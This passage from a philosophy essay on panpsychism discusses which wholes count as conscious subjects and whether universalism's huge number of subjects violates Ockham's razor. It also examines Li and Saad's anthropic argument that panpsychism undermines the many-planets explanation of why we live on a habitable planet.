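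If Barnett is right, no molecule, fibre, thread or sock is a subject, and neither is a brain. An electron could be one, since it has no known parts. A person would have to be some other simple thing, much as Leibniz believed. Seager objects that this view comes close to Descartes's dualism and fits badly with the evidence that consciousness depends on the large-scale workings of the brain. Mills (2020) observes in *Consciousness and Topology* that the view would overturn almost every materialist account of what people are.

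Rory Madden offers a less drastic explanation in *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject* (2012). In his view, we expect a subject to be in one piece, not to be simple. We can't take a pair of people seriously as a subject because the pair is not in one piece, but a human body ordinarily looks as if it is. The explanation also covers the magic goggles, which make the body look scattered. It would rule out a pair of socks as a subject but not a single sock, although being in one piece is hardly enough to make a sock conscious.

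A different explanation is that no conscious thing can be part of another. Seager illustrates this with Theodore Sider's example of a rock. Most of a rock would be a rock if the rest broke off, but while it belongs to the larger rock we don't count it as a second one. Similarly, a brain without 100,000 of its neurons could support a conscious person, but nobody thinks the brain now contains two people. If consciousness works like this, Descartes and Hobbes can't make up a further subject, because each is already conscious. Integrated information theory has the same consequence. But unless each carrot is conscious, this idea doesn't explain why a pair of carrots seems just as incapable of experience.

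Barnett's cases also give us a reason to distrust the intuition. A body seems able to have experiences when we see it in the ordinary way but not when we see it through the goggles, although the body itself hasn't changed. If our judgement depends on how we picture a thing, it is a poor guide to whether the thing is conscious.

Universalists have to say that the pair feels both pains, because each member feels one. Barnett compares this with calling a shirt stained because its collar is stained. The stain belongs primarily to the collar, and he doubts that a whole can have an experience even in this secondhand way. If a sock has its electrons' experiences only in the way a shirt has its collar's stain, then universalism adds little to Goff's claim that socks consist of conscious things. Universalists could reply that the pair seems to feel nothing because we are looking for someone who could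 compare the two pains or complain about both, and their view doesn't require such a person.

### What people ask when they ask about socks

Roelofs and Buchanan apply a similar reply to nearly all our judgements about what is conscious, arguing that these judgements concern only certain forms of consciousness, not consciousness as such. They find that people agree on a rough ranking, with awake adults at the top, followed by birds, mammals, babies and people who are dreaming. Most of us are unsure about fish, flies and human foetuses, we doubt that trees and bacteria are conscious, and we are confident that rocks and tables are not. We judge by whether a thing moves by itself, pursues goals and learns from the past.

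Rich consciousness includes perceiving, paying attention, remembering and planning. Roelofs says that panpsychists all deny that electrons do any of these, and agrees with a critic that the experience that remains "isn't the one most of us find interesting". A panpsychist who says that fish are conscious because everything is has not answered the question people are asking, which is about rich consciousness. On every view in this section, including universalism, a thread has no rich consciousness, since nothing in it remembers or plans. The views differ only on whether a thread has bare experience, which is so simple and unreflective that Roelofs thinks we can hardly imagine it.

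This removes much, but not all, of the conflict between panpsychism and common sense. Roelofs and Buchanan quote the philosopher Robert Kirk, who writes that "there is nothing it is like to be a brick". He is using the panpsychist's own definition of experience, so he can't just mean that bricks don't plan or remember. But evidence for his claim is hard to find. A sock lies in its drawer and learns nothing, which is good evidence that it has no rich consciousness. A panpsychist would expect the same behaviour, so it gives us no reason to either attribute bare experience to the sock or deny it.

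The table lists what the views imply for a sock in a drawer and for an awake person's brain. "Whole" means that the thing is itself a subject, "parts" means that only things inside it are subjects, and "belongs" means that it is only part of a larger subject.

| View | Electron | Molecule | Fibre | Thread | Sock | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unities are subjects | Whole | Whole, on Ruyer's test | Parts (hard to place) | Parts | Parts | Whole, or belongs to a conscious organism |
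| Universalism | Whole | Whole | Whole | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Integrated information theory | Unsettled | Probably whole | Probably parts | Probably parts | Probably parts | Whole, for a large area of it |
| Hybrid cosmopsychism | Belongs | Belongs | Belongs | Belongs | Belongs | Whole |
| Subjects must be simple | Possibly whole | At most parts | At most parts | At most parts | At most parts | At most parts, though a simple subject may occupy it |

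## Whether more conscious things make a costlier theory

Universalists hold that every collection of conscious parts is itself conscious, so they believe a thirty-gram sock contains far more subjects than its 10^25 electrons. Three electrons form seven collections: each electron by itself, the three pairs, and all three together. In general, n particles form 2^n − 1 collections, because each particle can be in or out, and the empty collection doesn't count. Ten particles form 1,023 collections, and a hundred form about 1.27 × 10^30. For the sock's electrons, the number of collections has about 3 × 10^24 digits.

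Philosophers who, like Lewis, care only about how many kinds of thing a theory posits won't object to these numbers. But Nolan's example of seventeen million neutrinos suggests that the number of things can matter too, and if large numbers count against any version of panpsychism, they should count against this one.

### One experience with many subjects

Roelofs answers that the extra subjects bring no extra experience. Many people think that both they and their brains are conscious, but not that this doubles the amount of consciousness. Similarly, Roelofs writes on The Brains Blog, a conscious trout-turkey adds no more consciousness than it adds gills or wings.

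Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, compares experiences with other features that a whole shares with its parts. A car is scratched if its roof is scratched, but there is only one scratch. If a person's head, torso and four limbs weigh ten kilograms each, the person weighs sixty kilograms, and we don't add the weight of the parts again to get 120. If experience works the same way and each of three electrons has one experience, the seven subjects formed by the electrons and their combinations have only three experiences between them, each belonging to four subjects. A hundred electrons would have a hundred experiences, shared among about 10^30 subjects.

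The obvious objection is that experiences are private, so no two subjects can have the very same one. Schwitzgebel (2021), reviewing Roelofs's book *Combining Minds*, illustrates this with cars. Two people who each own a 2009 Honda Accord drive the same model, but only people who travel together are in the very same car. Privacy seems to allow people to have the same experience only in the way that the two owners have the same car. Roelofs replies that this is plausible for subjects that don't overlap, such as two ordinary people, but not for a person and that person's brain. Schwitzgebel finds the reply reasonable.

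A harder objection starts from the way experiences affect one another. Three black discs, each missing a wedge, can look like whole discs behind the corners of a white triangle, but only if someone sees them together in the right arrangement. Pierfrancesco Basile and Sam Coleman use such effects to argue against sharing. Suppose a fibre has a single experience and the thread has that experience along with many others. The others would alter it in the thread, while in the fibre it would occur alone. One experience can't feel two different ways, so the thread's experience would have to be an additional one.

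Roelofs answers that an experience depends on which other experiences it is connected with, and that this connection exists whichever subject we consider. The experience therefore feels the same to the fibre as to the thread, so experiences the fibre doesn't have affect what it feels. Roelofs compares this to seeing the front of an object while being aware that it has a back.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that every conscious whole adds nothing to the theory. Roelofs accepts that when experiences are connected in this way, there is something it is like to have them together, and that this larger experience belongs only to a subject that has them all. Someone who feels an itch while hearing rain has an experience of this kind that no electron in their brain has. Roelofs thinks the larger experience can consist in the smaller ones and the connections between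 them, but says that if the experiences of different subjects couldn't be connected, the unified consciousness of a whole would always be emergent in some sense. So the claim that universalists add no experience is most secure for trout-turkeys, whose parts' experiences presumably have nothing to do with one another, and least secure for brains.

### Wholes that come for free

Lewis offered a more general reason not to count wholes. In *Parts of Classes* (1991), he argued that someone who already believes in some cats makes no further commitment by believing in the whole they compose. The whole is "nothing over and above the cats", because together or separately they are "the same portion of Reality". Many philosophers disagree, since the cats are many and the whole is one, and adding the whole seems to lengthen a list of everything that exists. Even if Lewis is right, his argument is about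 whether the whole exists, not whether it feels anything. A list that includes the weight of each thread in a sock can leave out the sock's weight, which follows from theirs. Whether it can also leave out the sock's experience depends on whether that follows from the threads' experiences.

Schaffer's rule, which he calls the Laser, would exempt more. In *What Not to Multiply Without Necessity* (2015), he proposes that only fundamental things count against a theory. He imagines a physicist, Esther, who posits 100 basic types of particle. Another physicist, Feng, then discovers that these particles consist of 10 types of string. Feng's theory includes 110 types of thing and Esther's only 100, but Feng's is clearly better. Schaffer concludes that we should count only Feng's 10 basic types.

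Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, think the example shows less than this. Feng's theory explains everything that Esther's does and also explains her particles, which is enough to make it better. They agree that we have a reason to prefer few basic things, because basic things are unexplained. But they argue that derived things can also count against a theory. Suppose that a third physicist, Dave, adds 200 particles to Feng's theory, all made of the same strings, although Feng's theory already explained all the evidence. That evidence doesn't support Dave's added particles, which makes it more likely that nothing does.

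Universalists resemble Dave in some ways. They believe that a sock's wearer and a passing bus together have an experience, though nobody has observed anything that this experience would help explain. But Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra allow in a footnote that a claim can be acceptable without empirical evidence if it follows logically from compelling premises. Universalists can use this exception because they argue that if experience is as basic as mass, it must belong to any collection of things that have it. Dave has no such argument, so the comparison is unfair to universalists unless their argument fails.

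Probability theory also gives universalists limited support. If one claim, A, entails another, B, then P(A) = P(A and B), so someone who accepts A can add B without making her theory less probable. But A can't be more probable than B. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that particles have experience and a 5% chance that the wearer and the bus jointly do. If she becomes convinced that the first claim entails the second, she has to lower the first figure or raise the second, and Schaffer's rule doesn't determine which.

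His rule also helps only if the derivation works. Schaffer says that derived things count against a theory only indirectly, through the basic things they depend on. If Goff is right that the existence of some subjects never by itself guarantees the existence of another, universalists need something like phenomenal bonding, and it would have to hold between a person and a bus as well as within a brain. Such an addition would be basic, so it would count in full.

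Schaffer also mentions a milder rule, on which derived things count for something, but less than basic ones. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra ask what the ratio would be. Almost any ratio would be a serious problem for universalists. If a derived subject counted for a billionth of a basic one, the collections that can be formed from just a hundred particles would together count for as much as about 10^21 basic subjects. Universalists therefore need derived subjects to count for nothing, or a reason to count experiences instead of subjects.

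### One claim about many things

The blog Conscious Entities complained that panpsychism puts an angel in every particle. A reader replied that Ockham's razor concerns only whether to posit angels, not how many. The blog answered that, by this reasoning, once Hercule Poirot had established that a death was murder, a thousand conspirators would be as attractive a hypothesis as one killer.

The author is right about the murder, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to electrons. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra quote an argument that a theory becomes less probable with each thing it posits, provided that the claims about these things are independent and equally probable. Suppose Poirot is 99% sure that each of a thousand suspects is guilty, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them are guilty is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. But as far as physicists can tell, all electrons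 are alike, and a panpsychist who identifies charge with a form of experience does so for every electron. The claims that each electron is conscious are therefore true or false together, so adding more conscious electrons doesn't make the theory less probable.

For the same reason, a theory with more conscious things in it can be shorter. If all hundred socks in a drawer are wool, "All of them are wool" describes them in five words. If only some are wool, and nothing else distinguishes them, specifying which ones requires a hundred yes-or-no answers. "All particles have experience" is similarly short, but "All and only systems of kind K have experience" is incomplete until someone says what K is. Taylor was right that spreading a feature widely doesn't reduce the number of its instances, but he didn't consider the length of the theory.

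In integrated information theory, for example, defining K involves defining Φ and requiring that no overlapping system be more integrated. Schwitzgebel thinks most theories of consciousness face a problem that calls for something like the second requirement. Whatever test a theorist proposes, such as monitoring one's own states, some parts of a brain will probably pass it, and so may companies and nations. A theorist who wants only the whole person to be conscious has to add a rule that excludes the others.

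This advantage is smaller than it looks. A theory's length depends on vocabulary, and someone with a single word for K could state both theories in a few words. Functionalists also take the statement about K to be a definition of experience, not a further law of nature. A boundary therefore adds complexity mainly for dualists and emergent panpsychists, who need a basic law to draw it.

Universalists also face a boundary between experiences that are unified and experiences that aren't. A person's itch and the sound of rain that the person hears belong together in a way that two people's itches presumably don't. Roelofs (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Combining Minds*, considers removing this boundary too, so that all the experiences in the universe are unified. Roelofs calls the idea "grotesquely counterintuitive" but allows that one could defend it as more parsimonious, since any precise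 boundary would be arbitrary. Nobody could verify it, however. Universalists could instead say that experiences are unified to the extent that they influence one another. This requires no exact boundary, but then unity isn't a basic feature of the world, and universalists have to explain how it arises from influence.

### Every possible experience everywhere

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024), in *Panomnipsychism*, describes a theory that is shorter still, though he doesn't believe it. On this theory, every piece of matter has every possible experience at every moment, so a rock has both an itch and the taste of tea. The theory can explain why Pruss did not seem to be experiencing hang-gliding while he wrote his post. It implies that his body had an experience of writing without hang-gliding and a separate experience of hang-gliding without writing. Since we never observe an absence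 of consciousness, no observation could refute the theory. It also needs no laws about which physical states go with which experiences, and Pruss concludes that it is much simpler than any competing theory.

Pruss considers two ways of understanding Ockham's razor. If the razor favours less complex theories, it favours panomnipsychism. If it favours theories with fewer things in them, Pruss thinks we should reject it, because a longer history contains more people, and the razor would then support the conclusion that the world will end soon. This second argument is too quick, because on Baker's account the preference for fewer things is weak when we already have reason to believe in things of that kind. We already believe in people and know where new ones come from, but we have no comparable reason to believe that rocks have experiences.

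The case shows that a short theory can be a bad one. Suppose a knitting pattern consists of a hundred stitches, each either knit or purl. The phrase "every pattern of a hundred stitches" describes all 2^100 patterns, but to specify the one in a particular sock's cuff, we need to say "knit" or "purl" a hundred times. Panomnipsychism is short because it omits the corresponding information about experience. It implies that someone wearing a woollen sock itches, but also that they have every other experience, so it can't explain why people itch when they put on wool.

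A reader asked Pruss what would be wrong with torture if the victim's pain existed anyway. He agreed that ethics largely falls apart on this theory. He also agreed that our experiences would no longer correlate with the external world, and said scepticism would soon follow. "All particles have experience" is a far more modest claim, but it too is short partly because it omits what the experiences are like and how they make up an itch, so panpsychists who add these details will have a longer theory.

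### Whitehead, Hartshorne and the price of one principle

Whitehead thought that we should apply each metaphysical idea as widely as possible, and suggested that this might be another aspect of Ockham's razor. Charles Hartshorne, an American philosopher who developed Whitehead's ideas, argued that since we know experience exists, opponents of panpsychism should give a reason for "admitting an additional factor of insentient matter". He claimed that causation, memory, perception and much else were all forms of a single principle, by which each experience creates something new out of earlier ones.

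Shepherd (1974), in *Panpsychism and Parsimony*, accepts that we may prefer the simpler of two otherwise satisfactory theories even without further evidence for it. But he argues that Whitehead and Hartshorne keep their principle simple by adding entities. To explain causation, Whitehead needs God to intervene almost continuously, giving each new event its aim. He also replaces a person's lasting self with a long series of momentary selves. Shepherd thinks extra entities violate Ockham's razor as much as extra principles do.

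His examples are not equally strong. God is only one more entity, and makes a theory less simple mainly by having a role nothing else has, which is more like an extra principle. The momentary selves are numerous, but one claim about what a self is applies to all of them, and they replace the lasting self instead of adding to it. A critic would do better to ask whether the momentary selves explain anything that a lasting self doesn't.

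Shepherd also discusses a version of panpsychism in which every basic thing has both a mental and a physical side. Its defenders can say that they need only one kind of thing where dualists need two, and critics can reply that the theory includes more minds than anyone needs. He concludes that Ockham's razor alone can't settle this dispute. That seems right, because each side measures simplicity differently.

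### What each version costs

If panpsychists attribute experience only to particles, the number of particles hardly counts against their theory, because physicists already believe in the particles and a single claim covers them all. That claim still needs defending, but it would be just as doubtful if there were only one electron. People also have experiences, such as itches, so particles can't be the only subjects. Panpsychists who accept this have to say which collections of particles are also subjects.

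Universalists say that every collection of conscious things is itself conscious. If experiences combine the way masses do, this enormous number of subjects is no more extravagant than the equally enormous number of collections that have mass. Universalism is then the most parsimonious version of panpsychism that counts people as subjects, because it needs no boundary between collections that are conscious and collections that aren't. But if the experience of a whole doesn't follow from the experiences of its parts, every collection needs a new experience of its own, and universalism is by far the least parsimonious version. Nobody has solved the combination problem, so we can't yet tell whether universalism is extravagant.

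Emergent panpsychists can't appeal to shared experiences or to Schaffer's rule, because they hold that a person's experience is something new and basic. They could avoid having to say which collections have experiences by adopting a law that every collection gives rise to a new one, but a hundred particles would then produce about 10^30 new basic experiences. A law that applies only to systems of kind K, such as brains, is much more parsimonious. It adds few subjects besides the particles, so the main addition to the theory is the law itself, which dualists need as well. If the particles' experiences fuse into the larger one and disappear, the number of subjects goes down each time a new one forms, but panpsychists still need a rule for when this happens.

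## Panpsychism and the explanation of why we live on a habitable planet

Even if extra subjects do not in themselves count against a theory, they could undermine an explanation that people accept for other reasons. Li and Saad (2022) argue in *Panpsychism and ensemble explanations* that panpsychism undermines a popular explanation of why some planet suits life. They define panpsychism as the view that the vast majority of conscious subjects are physical and inanimate, whether particles or large objects such as rocks. They compare it with a biological view, on which nearly all subjects are alive. Both are claims about where experience occurs, so physicalists and dualists could hold either.

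### Why observers find themselves on planets that suit life

Few planets meet the conditions for life, so it is striking that any does. According to the many-planets explanation, there are so many planets of so many kinds that some were bound to meet them. Li and Saad compare this to explaining why someone won a lottery by pointing out that people held many tickets with different numbers. Each explanation has two merits. Given the facts it cites, the outcome could not easily have failed to happen, and those facts are less puzzling than the outcome.

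The existence of many planets explains why there is a habitable planet, but not why we are on it. If you run into a stranger just as she discovers that her lottery ticket has won, the other tickets don't explain why you met a winner, because they don't affect the chance that her ticket wins. Similarly, the existence of other planets might seem irrelevant to why ours is habitable.

The usual answer is that we could not have found ourselves on any other kind of planet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, and in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* he compares it to fishing with a net. If all hundred fish in the catch are longer than six inches, we learn nothing about smaller fish if the net can't hold them. If only living things are observers, all observers are on planets that suit life, however many barren planets there are. So it is no coincidence that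 we are on one, whereas no selection effect keeps you from meeting people who lost the lottery.

Bostrom mentions philosophers who reject this answer because they think we need to explain why life arose on this particular planet. The existence of other planets can't explain that, so if these philosophers are right, panpsychists have no explanation to lose. Bostrom thinks they misunderstand the question. Li and Saad grant that the many-planets explanation is contestable but point out that few others are available.

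### A thousand planets

Suppose there are 1,000 planets, each with a million particles, and a hundred animals live on one of them. The biological view and panpsychism distribute subjects as follows:

| | Only living things have experience | All matter has experience |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects on the living planet | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| Subjects on the other 999 planets | 0 | 999,000,000 |
| Share of subjects on the living planet | 100% | About 0.1% |

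On the biological view, a subject is certain to be on the living planet, while on panpsychism only about one subject in a thousand is. Li and Saad conclude that panpsychists can explain why there is a habitable planet, and even why it has observers, since on their view every planet has them, but not why we are among the few observers who live on it.

Adding planets makes this worse. If there were a million planets, panpsychists would have to say that only one in a million subjects was on the living planet, while on the biological view the share would still be 100%. So the more planets a panpsychist relies on to explain why one of them is habitable, the more unusual our position becomes. A thirty-gram pebble on a barren planet contains about as many electrons as a thirty-gram sock, and the real numbers are far more extreme than those in the table.

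The argument against panpsychism depends on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, which says that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in some group, known as the reference class. He defends it in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), by imagining a hundred prisoners in separate cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. The prisoners know this but can't see their own cell's colour, so each should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. The argument against panpsychism requires a reference class that includes every subject, even an electron.

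But with such a wide reference class, panpsychists have a bigger problem than the one about planets. Only a hundred of the billion subjects in the example are animals, so the chance of being an animal is about one in ten million. Even if the living planet were the only planet, the chance would be about one in ten thousand. So anyone who reasons this way should find it surprising, if panpsychism is true, that we are not particles, before considering any other planet.

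The same argument applies to the multiverse explanation of why the constants of physics permit life. The cosmological constant, for example, affects how fast the universe expands, and only a limited range of values is compatible with life. If there are very many universes with different constants, some probably have suitable values, and on the biological view observers exist only in those. But a universe with unsuitable constants could still contain matter, and most panpsychists would have to say that this matter has experience.

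Li and Saad concentrate on planets because astronomers have observed other planets but have no such evidence of other universes. The multiverse explanation also requires belief in far more things. Giving up the planet explanation would therefore be a greater loss for panpsychists than giving up the multiverse one. If there turned out to be too few planets to explain why one suits life, Li and Saad could still make their argument with universes.

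### The objections Li and Saad consider

A panpsychist might argue that we live on a habitable planet because we are intelligent and almost all intelligent observers live on such planets. Li and Saad accept this as a good argument that we live on a habitable planet but deny that it explains why we do. Comparing the stranger's ticket with the winning number can prove that the stranger has won, but it is still puzzling that her number matched. Similarly, they think our being intelligent observers is as puzzling as our being observers on a habitable planet.

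The panpsychist could reply that our being intelligent needs no explanation, because we should compare ourselves only with other intelligent observers. Li and Saad answer with a thought experiment. Suppose a hundred patients, including you, are about to have one of two brain operations. After the first, all hundred will wake up as intelligent observers. After the second, only one will, though the rest will still have experiences. If you wake up intelligent, this seems good evidence that the surgeons performed the first operation. But if you compared yourself only with intelligent observers, it would be no evidence, since all of them are intelligent whichever operation was performed. Li and Saad claim only that panpsychists need an argument for making this comparison here, not that it is always wrong.

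A third objection is that if we can widen the comparison from intelligent observers to all observers, we can widen it again to all possible observers. Then the biological view fails too, because it doesn't explain why we exist while countless other possible observers don't. Li and Saad reply that a question beginning with "why" can ask for different things. Smoking may explain why Sally got lung cancer and her colleagues didn't, but not why she got it and the other members of her cigar club didn't. They distinguish three versions of the question about planets:

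- If we ask why we are intelligent observers on a habitable planet, not intelligent observers on a barren one, both views have a good answer.
- If we ask why we are actual observers on a habitable planet, not merely possible ones, neither view has an answer.
- If we ask why we are observers on a habitable planet, not observers on a barren one, only the biological view has an answer.

They rest their case on the last version. In a note, they allow that panpsychists could deny that it needs an answer.

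### Counting only subjects that can ask

The most natural reason to deny it is that only subjects able to ask the question should count. An electron on a barren planet can't wonder where it is, and everyone who can lives on a habitable planet. Several writers on the reference class help show whether this restriction is justified, although none of them is discussing panpsychism.

Bostrom gives a reason to leave things that can't think out of the reference class. He imagines a machine that creates a man and also, if a fair coin lands heads, puts a rock in the next room. The man should regard heads and tails as equally likely. He shouldn't reason that he would have been less likely to be the man if there were also a rock. The answer might be different if the machine would have made a second man instead of the rock. Bostrom points out that a rock can't bet or be mistaken, and that it seems inconceivable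 that one could be unsure whether one is the man or the rock. He assumes that the rock has no mind, but both points also apply to a rock or an electron with bare experience. Anyone who is unsure what they are is thinking, and so is not an electron. Bostrom leaves open whether creatures such as chimpanzees belong in the reference class.

We can't make the reference class as narrow as we like. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the book, Bostrom imagines that you have a black beard and are in one of three rooms, each with one person in it. On one theory, two of the three people have black beards, and on the other, only one does. Your beard seems to favour the first theory by two to one. But if you compared yourself only with people exactly like you, your beard would favour neither. A panpsychist who counts every subject able to ask the question avoids this problem, because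 people without black beards can ask it too. Bostrom also sees no need to put all observers in one class, and suspects that reasonable people can disagree about which class to use.

Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, proposes a more precise rule, which includes exactly those observers that you could be, given what you know. We know that we are people, so this rule excludes electrons. Friederich accepts that when we try to explain a fact, we have to set aside our knowledge of it. But if we set aside only our knowledge of where we live, we still know that we can think, so electrons are still excluded. To include them, we would have to set aside nearly everything we know. Discussing a similar case, Friederich doubts that anyone could say what it would be reasonable to believe with so little information.

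The surgery story doesn't show that electrons should count either. Each patient existed before the operation, and the second operation gave each only a one in a hundred chance of waking up intelligent. This alone explains why waking up intelligent is evidence that the first operation was performed. By contrast, we did not exist before we had bodies, waiting to become either people or electrons.

The physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, make a similar complaint about cosmologists who assume that humans are typical observers. They imagine a theory on which Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than Earth does. It would be absurd to reject this theory without looking at Jupiter, just because it makes us unusual. Rejecting it would make sense if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the solar system and got a human, but nobody did.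 Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, answers that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations must add up to 1, and that once they do, the evidence favours theories on which we are typical. He agrees, though, that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical. Bostrom's prisoner example also weakens the complaint, since the prisoners should be 90% confident of being in blue cells even if no random process put them there. But their situation differs from ours because they don't know which cell they are in, and we already know that we are not electrons.

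Counting every subject also leads to surprising results about animals. In *Ants are not Conscious*, Standish (2008) calculates that if all animals down to the size of a tiny worm were conscious, only about one conscious animal in 100,000 would weigh more than ten kilograms. Since we weigh more than that, he concludes that most animals, including ants, are probably not conscious. He mentions counting only those able to understand such arguments but chooses the widest class. Anyone who uses the same class against panpsychism should be ready to accept conclusions about ants that rest on no evidence about their behavior or nervous systems.

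Panpsychists can also count every subject and add the self-indication assumption, on which a theory is more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, use it to answer the example about Jupiter. In the thousand-planet example, panpsychism implies about ten million times as many subjects as the biological view, so it starts with ten million times the probability. It also makes our being animals ten million times less likely, so the effects cancel. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows that they cancel for any reference class that includes everyone who could have your evidence. This reasoning also gives the expected result in the surgery story, where a hundred patients wake up intelligent after one operation and one patient does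 after the other operation.

The self-indication assumption has a well-known drawback. Someone who accepts it would consider a theory with ten trillion intelligent species a trillion times more probable than an otherwise equally good theory with ten, and hardly any experiment could change their mind. Neal rejects both this assumption and the self-sampling assumption because he finds them ad hoc and the choice of a reference class arbitrary, not because of this drawback. He instead uses everything one knows and remembers as evidence and ignores the question of which observer one is. Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), calls this a useful approach, on which our existence is no evidence about whether there are observers on Jupiter. It is also no evidence about whether electrons have experience, because people with our memories exist on either view. These methods can show that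 our position is no evidence against panpsychism, but they don't explain why we are on a habitable planet, which is what Li and Saad ask panpsychists to do.

### An explanation lost

This problem is separate from the objection that panpsychists believe in too many things. Lewis thought that only the number of kinds counts against a theory, and Schaffer thought that only fundamental things do. Neither view helps a panpsychist, because even if the extra subjects are all of one kind or aren't fundamental, nearly all of them are on barren planets, and their location causes the problem. If the electrons in every sock on Earth had experience but those in the rocks of other planets didn't, the many-planets explanation would work as well as it does on the biological view.

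Panpsychists can still explain why there is a habitable planet and why creatures who can think about planets live on one. They can't explain why we are subjects on a habitable planet rather than subjects on a barren one, and this counts against panpsychism only if it needs explaining. The case for leaving electrons out of the reference class seems stronger than the case for including them, since nobody could be unsure whether they are an electron. But Li and Saad are right that panpsychists have to argue for leaving them out.

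Some related views avoid the argument. Panprotopsychists don't believe that particles are subjects, so they can accept the many-planets explanation as it stands. So can a hybrid cosmopsychist like Goff, as long as the laws that create new subjects apply only to brains or other living things. On that theory, the universe is a single subject that has experience on every planet but is not located on any one of them.
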